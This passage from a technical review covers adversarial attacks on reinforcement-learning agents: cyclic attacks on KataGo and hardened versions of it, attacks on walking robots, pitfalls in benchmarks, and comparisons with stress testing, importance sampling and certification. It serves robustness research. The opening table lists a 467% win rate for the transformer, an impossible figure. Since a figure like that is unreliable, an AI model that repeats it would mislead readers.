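| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
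| After nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The transformer result shows that convolution is not the only cause of the vulnerability, but it is weaker evidence about transformers in general. The network trained for only 563 GPU-days and needed 32,768 visits to reach an estimated top-human level. Its attacker used more compute than the network, mostly from training the original cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is also a cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to build a ring, but they have not tested this directly.

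### How much did the defences gain?

All the defended programs fail the test of human robustness, because an amateur could avoid nearly every loss to the ring by capturing the stones inside it and could avoid the gift attack by not offering the gift.

The defences did make attacks harder. Against the version hardened for nine rounds, the separate attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training brought little improvement. The original attacker, by contrast, had adapted quickly to more search when it faced the undefended KataGo. The final attacker did win at high search, but its training took 7,337 GPU-days in total, about 3.3 times as many as the original attacker's.

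The value of this gain to a developer depends on who might attack. It could deter someone with a small budget, particularly if the agent always has time to search. It offers less protection once a successful attack is public, because others can copy the moves without training anything. A human expert reproduced several of the attacks on the defended programs.

In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a faster way to generate varied attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Each new ring looked much like the last to a human player, but what KataGo learned from one did not transfer reliably to the next. The method would have to teach the network to recognise rings in general or cover a very large number of cases.

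### Go programs since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, published in 2025, presents ResTNet, a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers to handle the whole board better. Its win rate in full-size Go was 60.9%, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional network, and the paper reports progress on circular patterns. Tseng and colleagues describe an earlier version of ResTNet as more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable. Positions from an old attack are an easier test than a new attacker that can search for remaining weaknesses.

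KataGo has also moved to transformers. According to the update log on its training site, the first official release with transformer support came out on 29 July 2026, and the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Self-play began switching to them in late August.

These networks are far more capable than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so the 2024 result does not show whether they share its weakness. No attack on them appears to have been published. Their official ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, and such games would not reveal a blind spot that all the networks share.

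### Why did hardening work better on a walking robot?

When Shi and colleagues repaired ANYmal's controller, a new attacker failed to topple it, even when orientation errors were larger than those that had toppled the original. Every hardened version of KataGo, however, lost to a new attacker.

The attackers' freedom probably explains much of the difference. ANYmal's attacker could change only a few quantities, within narrow limits and at a limited speed. A Go attacker has hundreds of moves and can build almost any arrangement of stones, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of what it might do. Gleave and colleagues' runner supports this explanation. It was also a walking robot, but its opponent could adopt any posture, and a new adversary beat the repaired runner. Benaharon and colleagues' attacking programs also had wide freedom, and by the fifth and sixth rounds they were increasingly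 targeting the robot's new defences.

A robot may also have general defenses. A wider stance or a quicker recovery step helps against many pushes and sensor errors, including some that were absent from its training. KataGo seems to have no similar defense. If it misjudges whether a ring of stones is safe, it can lose the game however well it plays elsewhere.

The robot also faced a much weaker test. Shi and colleagues report one further attack on the repaired competition controller, whereas Tseng and colleagues trained several attackers from different starting points, some for thousands of GPU-days. In the Go experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against victims that used even moderate search, but the ninth-round attacker later beat all of those victims. A tester who stopped after round five, six or eight could have concluded that KataGo was robust.

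## What does a failed attack prove, and how should a test be run?

As the Go experiments showed, the strongest attack found so far may not be the strongest possible. Let J(π, h) be the expected return of a victim with policy π under attacker h, and let H contain every attacker that the threat model allows. The worst-case return is

J_wc(π) = min over h in H of J(π, h)

A tester who trains n attackers learns only n of these values. None of them can be lower than the minimum over all of H, so

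J_wc(π) ≤ min{J(π, h₁), …, J(π, hₙ)}

Suppose a robot's return without an attack is 5,000, and ten attackers reduce it to between 3,200 and 4,900. Its worst-case return is at most 3,200, but it could be 3,100 or 0. Testing an eleventh attacker could lower this upper limit but not raise it. For failure rates, tests give a lower limit instead. If one attacker makes the robot fall in 40% of episodes, the best possible attacker makes it fall at least that often.

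An attack that succeeds within the threat model proves a weakness, but one that fails may only mean that the search was weak. Only a certificate can guarantee a minimum return.

The inequality is about expected returns, which a tester estimates by averaging over a limited number of episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of 2,000, an average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 63. The lowest of many such averages also tends to be slightly too low, because which attacker appears strongest is partly due to chance. Measuring that attacker again on new episodes removes this bias.

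### Attackers that suit one defence and not another

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested six defences against input attacks on simulated robots: the regulariser, RADIAL, ATLA, PA-ATLA, WocaR and their own method, Advis. Advis reuses episodes from ordinary training to estimate the agent's return under attack, giving more weight to episodes whose actions an attack would make more likely.

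Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers, which choose a harmful direction for the victim's action, with 432 combinations of settings such as learning rates. For each defence, they listed the strongest 5%, or about 22 combinations. They compared the lists using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that shared four combinations would have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. They describe the similarity between the lists as low.

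Every attacker in this comparison trained against the defence it faced, so training a new attacker for each defence is not enough; the tester also has to retune its settings. If a research group tunes its attacker on an older defence and reuses the settings on its own new one, the new defence may look stronger just because the settings don't suit it.

Earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200 attackers. Suppose 1% of settings produce an attacker that defeats a particular agent. A tester who tries 30 settings at random has a 74% chance of finding no such attacker. With 70 settings the chance is 49%, and with 432 it is about 1%.

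Trying more settings of one attack may still miss a weakness that a different kind of attack would find. The table shows results for Walker, the simulated two-legged robot, with ε = 0.05. The maximal action difference attack involves no learning. Each figure for a learned attack comes from the strongest of 432 robust Sarsa, 600 SA-RL or 1,296 PA-AD attackers.

| Defence | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
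|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulariser | 6,129 | 5,959 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| RADIAL | 3,114 | 3,049 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| ATLA | 6,132 | 5,994 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 5,750 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| WocaR | 6,403 | 6,320 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 4,594 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

A tester who used only the maximal action difference attack would have concluded that all six agents were robust, since each kept at least 97% of its return. PA-ATLA, which was trained against PA-AD attackers, performed fairly well against them, but the robust Sarsa attack cut its return by 72%.

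A companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), tested the same three learned attacks against eight defences on each of three robots. Robust Sarsa, the oldest attack, did the most damage in 13 of the 24 cases, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in only three, even though PA-AD had by far the most attackers here and had usually been the strongest in its designers' own tests. Some of the margins are tiny, but the results are a good reason to run several kinds of attack.

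The scores also have weaknesses. Andam and colleagues tested WocaR without its usual regulariser. In the companion paper, adding it back raised the worst result on Walker from 185 to 4,444, so the table is unfair to the published version of WocaR. Andam and colleagues also chose which trained agents to report partly by how well each did against the full set of attackers. The chosen agents may therefore have weaknesses that these attackers happened to miss, and a new set of attackers would give a fairer test.

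Both papers also report the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes and so can hide a fall that happens in one episode out of five. If an attack made a robot score 0 in 200 episodes and 5,000 in the other 800, the ordinary mean would be 4,000, but the interquartile mean would still be 5,000.

Testing one agent on one robot against all 2,328 attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours, or 58 days on a single processor. The agents were small networks, with two layers of 64 neurons. Nobody could test KataGo this way, because training a single attacker against it took thousands of GPU-days.

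Trying a random sample of settings takes less computation than a full search. Andam and colleagues tried samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings for robust Sarsa attacks on PA-ATLA. None beat the strongest attack from the full search, but larger samples came closer. A tester with little computing power could start this way, though the comparison covers only one attack and one defence.

### Averaging over the strongest attackers

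Averaging an agent's returns over all attackers can hide a few disastrous results among many mild ones. In one comparison of five agents, Andam and colleagues found that the mean and the median ranked an agent with catastrophic failures above one with none. They recommend reporting the minimum return and the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average return over the α% of attackers against which the agent does worst.

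Suppose we test two agents against the same 20 attackers. Agent A scores 0 against one attacker and 5,000 against each of the other 19, while agent B scores 4,000 against each of the 20.

| Attackers included | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% (one attacker) | 0 | 4,000 |
| Worst 10% (two) | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Worst 25% (five) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All 20 | 4,750 | 4,000 |

Which agent looks better depends on α. In Walker, Advis beat the regulariser when α was 2% or less and lost to it at higher values. Andam and colleagues suggest using a small α when rare failures are unacceptable.

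CVaR also depends on which attackers the tester includes. If the tester adds 20 useless attackers that leave agent A at 5,000, agent A's CVaR at 10% rises from 2,500 to 3,750, while its minimum stays at 0. CVaR figures from studies with different sets of attackers are therefore hard to compare. The minimum better shows whether a serious weakness exists, while CVaR gives some idea of how easily an attacker would find it.

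### What does RoAd-RL standardise?

Different research groups often use different code, budgets and scores. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library meant to make results comparable across groups. It has standard interfaces for the agent, the attack, the defence and the score. At each step the attack alters the observation, the defence processes the result, and the agent acts on it. The library also fixes how random seeds are generated and stores results in a common format.

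RoAd-RL does not include learned attackers. Its three attacks are FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the few readings that most affect the agent's choice. All three use the agent's gradients to compute each change separately. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists the same three attacks for version 0.0.2. Mohan and colleagues plan to add black-box attacks and environments with several agents. For now, an agent that does well in RoAd-RL has passed the kind of test that all six Walker agents would have passed.

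The attack code also receives the agent but not the defence, so the attacker cannot adapt to the defence. One defence replaces each reading with the average of the last three. If the attacker changes three successive readings by +ε, −ε and +ε, their average changes by only ε/3. An attacker that knew about the averaging could add ε to every reading, which would change the average by the full ε.

Mohan and colleagues tested six agents on a spacecraft landing game and a highway driving task. They plotted each agent's return against ε, from 0 to 0.05, and divided the area under this curve by the area for the unattacked agent, so a score of 1 means no loss. In the landing game, averaging raised the score of an agent trained with SAC from 0.590 to 0.752 under PGD, though part of this gain may be due to the attack not taking the defence into account. On the highway, averaging lowered the SAC agent's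 score from 1.004 to 0.530, so the defence did far more harm than the attack.

Some high scores are not evidence of robustness. The PPO agent in the landing game scored above 1 under all three attacks, which the researchers attribute to its poor performance without an attack. On the highway, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every defence. An agent would get this result if it did the same thing whatever it observed, or if the software had failed to change its inputs.

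A single score for all budgets can also hide where an agent fails. An agent that loses nothing up to ε = 0.025 but scores 0 at ε = 0.05 gets 0.75. One that loses a quarter of its return at every budget above zero gets almost the same score, 0.76. A developer whose sensors can err by 0.05 would much prefer the second agent.

### Other ways to get the wrong answer

Random seeds affect the victim's training, the attacker's training and the test episodes. Running 1,000 test episodes reduces only the error from the episodes themselves. Someone comparing two training methods needs several victims from each, because one victim may be unusually weak. A developer about to deploy a particular agent needs to train several attackers against that agent.

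The same attack can look very different if one study reports its best attacker and another reports the average, as happened with You Shall Not Pass. The number of attempts also matters, since the best of 100 attackers will usually do more damage than the best of ten. Nakanishi and colleagues dealt with this by training about 70 attackers of each learned type against every agent and keeping the worst score.

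The same ε can give an attacker a larger budget against one agent than against another. Nakanishi and colleagues scaled each attack using the input rescaling that the victim had learned. If one agent divides a joint's speed by 2 radians per second and another divides it by 4, an ε of 0.05 lets the attacker change the reading by 0.1 radians per second for the first agent and 0.2 for the second.

A test also cannot compare defences if the attack budget ε is so large that every agent fails, or so small that none does. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its final agents at six values of ε from 0 to 0.2, rather than relying on one.

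A bug in an attack's code can make an agent look robust. Andam and colleagues found a bug in the regulariser code that most later projects had copied. During training, the regulariser searches for the false reading that changes the agent's action most. The search starts from the true reading, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move away from that point. The bug made the noise too small early in training. The maximal action difference attack searches for the same kind of false reading, so a similar bug there would leave the victim almost undisturbed, and a tester could easily mistake this for a strong defence.

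The attacker's reward may also target the wrong failure. For example, an attacker that minimised ANYmal's reward never learned to topple it. Counting falls or crashes would reveal this problem, which an average return might hide.

Simulators add errors of their own. For example, they approximate the contact between a foot and the floor, and an attacker can learn to exploit the approximation, so an attack that works in simulation might fail on a real robot. An attack that fails in simulation might also work on the real robot if the simulator leaves out loose gravel or a worn joint. Scores from different versions of a simulator may not be comparable, and older code for these attacks depends on versions of the robot environments that nobody maintains any more.

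### A test procedure

The following procedure uses a four-legged inspection robot as an example.

1. Define the failure as something a tester can count, such as the robot's body touching the ground within 60 seconds. Reward the attacker for causing that event. If it is too rare at first, add smaller rewards for progress towards it, such as tilting the robot.

2. Write down the threat model before training any attackers. State what the attacker can see and change, how quickly it can change it, and whether it knows about the defences. Give limits in physical units, such as 3 degrees of orientation error, and explain where they come from.

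3. Freeze the whole system that will be deployed, including any filters and backup controllers, and record its version. Measure how often it fails with no attack and with random disturbances of the same size. Check that its actions change when its observations do.

4. Try the attack on an agent known to be weak, such as one trained without a defence. Then raise the budget against the real victim until something fails. If even absurdly large changes have no effect, suspect the code.

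5. Train several kinds of attacker against the frozen system, each with a range of settings and at least three seeds. Give the attackers access to the defences, and to the victim's weights if the developer has them. *UACER* (2025) follows the basic order, fixing the finished agent before training a dedicated adversary against it. Include attackers that start from random weights. When comparing defences, give each the same number of attackers and the same computing time.

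6. Plot the worst result so far against the number of attackers trained. If it is still getting worse when the computing budget runs out, say so in the report. If it has levelled off, try one more kind of attacker before stopping.

7. Run the strongest attackers again on new episodes. Report the failure rate and the ordinary mean return, with their margins of error.

8. Find the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds, and define success in advance, for example as a fall in at least 10% of episodes. Train new attackers at each budget instead of shrinking an old attack. Also try every successful attacker at all the larger budgets, in case the new ones do worse.

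9. Watch recordings of the failures and sort them by cause. Repeat the most important ones in a second simulator or, where it is safe, on the real robot. Check whether a competent controller could have avoided each failure.

10. Report every run, including those that failed, with its seed, settings and computing time. Give the best and average attackers, and CVaR if there are enough of them. If no attack succeeded, write "no attack found" and describe the search, rather than calling the robot robust.

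11. After a repair, repeat the normal performance tests and attack again. Use the old attackers, fine-tuned versions of them and new ones trained from scratch, with at least as much computing time as the first round.

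## How do adversarial policies compare with other ways of testing?

A successful attack shows that an agent can fail, but developers usually also want to know how often it will fail in normal use. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three tasks in checking a system against a safety requirement:

- *Falsification* means finding any situation in which the system breaks the requirement.
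- *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the failure with the highest probability.
- *Failure probability estimation* means calculating how often the system will break the requirement.

An adversarial policy is a tool for falsification, which means searching for cases where the agent fails. To rank failures by likelihood or estimate their rate, a tester also needs a *disturbance model*, which gives the probability of each push, sensor error or manoeuvre by another driver.

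### Random trials and the rule of three

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run many episodes under randomly drawn conditions and count the failures. If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

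By an approximation called the *rule of three*, the failure rate after 1,000 episodes without a failure is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives upper limits of 5.8% after 50 trials without a failure and 13.9% after 20. It also warns that robot trials may not be independent, because they often share a setup or an operator. For example, a thousand walks on one laboratory floor are weak evidence about how often a robot would fail on other floors.

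Ruling out very rare failures this way takes an enormous number of trials. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that thinks one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million test miles without such an accident to be 95% confident that its cars were worth deploying.

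When some trials fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use it in *CORE-RL* to test agents whose suppliers keep the internal details secret. They add random noise to the agent's readings and commands, and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at each noise level. An episode counts as a failure if the agent breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task, so an agent cannot pass by stopping early. For a buyer who accepts a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough. They call the result a certificate, but it applies to random noise, not to every disturbance within a limit.

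An agent can have a very low failure rate under random disturbances and still have a serious weakness. For example, a robot might fall only if ten successive pushes come from particular directions, with eight possible directions each time. Ten random pushes would match that sequence about once in 8¹⁰ (1.07 billion) attempts, so 1,000 short trials would almost certainly miss it. The 0.3% limit still holds for random pushes, but an attacker who has learned the sequence can topple the robot every time. The standard push tests on ANYmal missed a weakness in the same way.

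A harmful sequence may also be more common in reality than in the test. A side wind can push a robot in the same direction for ten steps in a row, which independent random pushes almost never do.

### Domain randomisation as a test

Engineers use domain randomisation mainly for training, but they can also test a finished agent under randomly varied physics, noise and disturbances. The test gives a failure rate for the distribution they chose, which may differ from the one the agent meets in deployment. If a robot falls on 10% of its walks across wet floors and never on dry ones, a test with half the floors wet would give a failure rate of 5%. In a warehouse where 1% of walks cross a wet floor, the rate would be 0.1%.

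Random variation also rarely produces the coordinated disturbances that a learned attacker finds. Shi and colleagues trained a walking controller under random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. A learned attacker with the same force limit still toppled the robot. They then lowered the limit until the robot stayed up, and measured robustness by the smallest force that still toppled it. The controller trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, and further training against the attacker made it even more robust.

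Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained a humanoid controller with random disturbances. It did well in a random test but failed against a learned attacker, so a developer who ran only the random test would have had no warning of the failure.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* also uses a learned attacker, but rewards it for choosing likely disturbances. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system in 2015. As *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) explains, the goal is to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the attacker can maximise the sum of their logarithms:

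maximise Σ_t ln p(x_t | s_t), where the episode must end in failure

Here x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car followed hand-written rules rather than a learned policy. The attacker controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their positions and velocities. It received:

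- 0 if the car hit a pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian) if time ran out without a collision
- −ln(1 + M) at every other step

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a disturbance is. For a single quantity, it is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. The pedestrian is expected to keep walking at a constant velocity, and the sensor error is expected to be zero. The large penalty for failing to cause a collision makes a collision the attacker's main goal, and the small penalties favour more likely ways of causing one.

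This reward is only a rough substitute for probability. Under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, four disturbances of one standard deviation each are more than 10²⁰ times as likely as a single disturbance of ten standard deviations. But the total penalty is 4 × ln 2 ≈ 2.77 for the four small disturbances and only ln 11 ≈ 2.40 for the large one, so the attacker would get a higher reward for the far less likely option.

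The attacker caused collisions from all three starting layouts. In one, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. A developer could fix this by making the car account for pedestrians beyond the kerb. In the other two, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, so the developer had nothing to fix. They suggest searching only for collisions that are the car's fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) addresses this problem using formal rules of responsibility on the road.

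Koren and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with tree search, the method used in the aircraft work. In every layout, reinforcement learning found a more probable collision. They report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but they calculated the tree search figure by multiplying the average number of steps for one search by 100 to represent a reliable result. A single tree search found the collision that was the car's fault in about 18,500 steps, while reinforcement learning took 800,000.

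An attacker rewarded for likely disturbances may also learn to choose only those and never cause a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. The distance term in the crossing study helps prevent this, but a tester may not have such a measure of progress. Koren and Kochenderfer found failures without one by using Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising situations and explores from there.

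Even a perfect search finds the most likely sequence, which may belong to an uncommon kind of failure. For example, one sequence leading to a fall might have a probability of one in a million, while 1,000 different sequences leading to a collision each have a probability of one in ten million. The search would return the fall, although collisions are 100 times as common.

Adaptive stress testing has contributed to the approval of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests that revealed several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype and compared it with the older system, TCAS. The results formed part of the certification case for ACAS X. In 2026 Sitorus and colleagues extended the method to ships, training an attacker to steer several vessels towards one with collision avoidance software. They could also use the trained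 attacker on another version of the software, whereas replaying a single recorded collision might not cause another one.

### Estimating a crash rate from staged danger

Random testing needs about 30/p episodes to estimate a failure rate p to within 30% at 90% confidence. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by making failures more common in the test and then correcting for the change. The tester draws each episode x from an artificial distribution q(x) instead of the natural distribution P(x), and multiplies each failure by a weight W(x) = P(x)/q(x):

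failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ)

F(xᵢ) is 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 natural drives, and the car under test crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one in 100,000 drives. A tester stages the cut-in on half of 1,000 test drives and sees 50 crashes, a raw crash rate of 5%. To correct for this, the tester weights each crash by the cut-in's natural frequency divided by its test frequency, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. In natural traffic, the tester would have needed about five million drives to see 50 crashes.

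Real traffic offers far too many possible manoeuvres for a tester to choose q by hand. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to choose it. The surrounding cars mostly follow a model of natural driving. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes an adversarial manoeuvre. The weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights at each step:

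W(x) = Π_t P(u_t | s_t) / q(u_t | s_t)

Here u_t is what the surrounding cars do at step t. Steps at which they drive naturally contribute a factor of 1.

Most moments on a road are uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from them. Dense reinforcement learning deletes these moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. Feng and colleagues first tried this on an ordinary adversarial policy, whose only goal was to make the car crash. Deleting 99.3% of the time steps let the policy learn to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

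They then trained traffic to estimate the crash rate on simulated 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway. The car crashed on 0.321% of drives in the trained traffic and on about one in 6.3 million in natural traffic. After they reweighted the trained-traffic results, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the test. Reaching 30% precision took an average of 91,000 drives in the trained traffic and 190 million in natural traffic, about 2,100 times as many.

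They also tested a real car running Autoware on two tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. The estimates reached 30% precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with 25 million and 21 million for natural traffic. These speed-ups of more than 100,000 times exclude the simulation needed to train the traffic. The estimates also depend on how well the natural driving model matches real roads. The experiments varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not the weather.

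### Why reweighting cannot turn every attack into a crash rate

Reweighting gives the right answer on average only if q assigns some probability to every failure that can happen naturally. An adversarial policy that has converged on a single attack does not meet this condition.

In the cut-in example, the car might also crash 10% of the time when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, which happens on one natural drive in 1,000. This would add one crash per 10,000 drives, ten times the risk from cut-ins. If the staged traffic almost never brakes hard, 1,000 test drives would probably include no such crash. The estimate would stay near one in 100,000 with a small apparent margin of error, although the true rate would be 11 times as high.

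Feng and colleagues encountered this kind of underestimate when they trained their traffic on data collected by its own current policy, and avoided it by collecting the data with a fixed policy instead. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) also warns that estimates become less stable when failures fall into several separate groups.

Including some ordinary tests partly solves this problem. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) draw a fixed share ε of scenarios from the natural distribution and the rest from those that a network predicts to be dangerous. No weight can then exceed 1/ε, so with ε = 0.1 no failure counts more than tenfold. A failure the network misses can still take a long time to appear. If one test in ten comes from natural traffic, it would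 take about 100,000 drives on average to see one hard-braking crash.

### Predicting dangerous starting conditions

Good agents fail too rarely for a network to learn from their failures alone. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a failure predictor on data from the agent's own training, when earlier, weaker versions failed more often. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions from the usual distribution and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.

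They tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 with random testing to 33 for the humanoid, and from 1,000 to 5 for the car. The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 episodes. At a failure rate of one in 110,000, a random test of that length would have about a 7% chance of finding no failures.

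The predictor also speeds up importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes with the predictor, and 510,000 without it, to have a 95% chance of estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three. In a separate comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing found no failures in 36, so it could not rank those 36.

This method chooses only the starting conditions, all of which the agent could meet in normal use. The failures it finds are therefore easier to relate to ordinary use than those caused by an adversarial policy, but it cannot find a weakness that appears only when someone keeps interfering during the episode. It also assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to those of its predecessors.

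*FairTest* (2026) describes two later tools that use similar ideas. INDAGO learns from failures during training and detects 50% more failures than the previous best method. PRT takes half as much effort to find a failure as random testing.

### Comparing tests on the same agents

*Optimisation-based falsification* repeatedly changes a scenario and keeps the changes that bring the agent closer to failing. *Fuzzing*, a method from software testing, generates many altered inputs to look for crashes. Both typically produce a particular scenario that a developer can replay, while an adversarial policy can react to what the agent does.

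*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on the same agents, giving each method 12 hours. The table shows average results over five runs for a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground (BipedalWalker) and a driving agent in the CARLA simulator. The robot fails if it falls, and the car fails if it collides with something or doesn't reach its destination.

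| Method | Robot: tests | Robot: failures | Car: tests | Car: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |

On the robot, random testing found more failures than four of the five fuzzers, mainly because it ran more tests. QDFuzz's tests were about three times as likely to cause a fall, but QDFuzz ran fewer than a third as many tests as random testing. Choosing tests carefully mattered more for the car, where each simulation was slow and random testing came fourth. The car results varied widely between runs, so their order is uncertain.

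The method that finds the most failures may not find the most faults. Kang and colleagues counted two failures as different if the starting condition or the path differed. When they grouped the car's failures by behaviour, those found by MDPFuzz fell into only two groups on average, compared with six for random testing and ten for G-Model. The methods also rarely found failures from the same starting conditions, which is a good reason to use more than one.

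To exclude impossible scenarios, Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a separately trained agent succeeded in the same scenario. This check, which resembles the model driver that Xiao and colleagues used to judge crashes, misses any weakness that both agents share. Retraining on the failures made the agents more robust in most cases, and the gains were largest when the failures came from methods designed to find varied ones.

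The study did not include adversarial policies, so it doesn't show how a learned attacker would compare with a good fuzzer given the same computing time.

### Choosing a method

Developers can use several methods on the same fault. For example, an adversarial policy might reveal that a robot falls when a sensor error coincides with a sudden turn. Developers could then use records from working robots to model how often such errors and turns occur, and importance sampling to estimate how often they combine to cause a fall. Human testers can also judge which failures matter, although the volunteers who tried to topple the simulated robot rarely succeeded.

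| Method | Needs | Yields | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | Realistic conditions and many independent episodes | A failure rate with a margin of error | Very rare failures and deliberate sequences |
| Domain randomisation | Ranges for physics, noise and disturbances | A failure rate under the chosen distribution | The real failure rate if that distribution is wrong, and coordinated disturbances |
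| Falsification and fuzzing | A simulator, a definition of failure and often a measure of how close the agent is to failing | Failing scenarios that developers can replay | How often those scenarios occur, and often failures that need a reacting opponent |
| Failure prediction | Records of failures by earlier or similar agents | Dangerous starting conditions | New kinds of failure, and those that need interference during an episode |
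| Importance sampling | A model of natural disturbances and a way to make failures more common | A failure rate from far fewer tests | Failures that the artificial distribution rarely produces |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator and a probability for each disturbance | A likely sequence that ends in failure | The overall failure rate, and common failures made up of many unlikely sequences |
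| Adversarial policy | Many episodes against the fixed agent, and limits on the attacker | A failure that an attacker can cause, and how reliably | How often the failure occurs in normal use, and weaknesses the search did not reach |
| Human testers | Time, expertise and a way to interact with the agent | Failures that people recognise as important, including some that nobody defined in advance | Fast or precisely timed sequences |

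## What can certification guarantee that an attack cannot?

An attack shows that an agent's worst-case return is no higher than a certain value. A certificate proves that it is no lower than a certain value, whatever the attacker does within a stated limit. If C(π) is the certified return of a victim with policy π, then

C(π) ≤ J_wc(π) ≤ min{J(π, h₁), …, J(π, hₙ)}

A certificate gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the strongest attack found gives an upper bound. For example, a robot might be required to keep a return of at least 3,000 when its orientation estimate is wrong by up to 3 degrees. If an attack within that limit cuts the return to 2,500, the robot fails the requirement. If a certificate guarantees 3,200, the robot passes, and there is no need to search for more attacks within the limit. If the certificate guarantees only 1,000 and the strongest attack found leaves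 a return of 4,000, it is still unknown whether the robot meets the requirement. The gap of 3,000 points could be due to weak attacks, a loose proof or both.

The floor and the ceiling must describe the same agent and the same threat model. This is easy to get wrong because some methods change the agent to certify it, for example by adding noise to its readings, and the certificate then covers only the changed agent. Some certificates cover only one decision, while others cover the return over a whole episode.

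### Following every possible reading through the network

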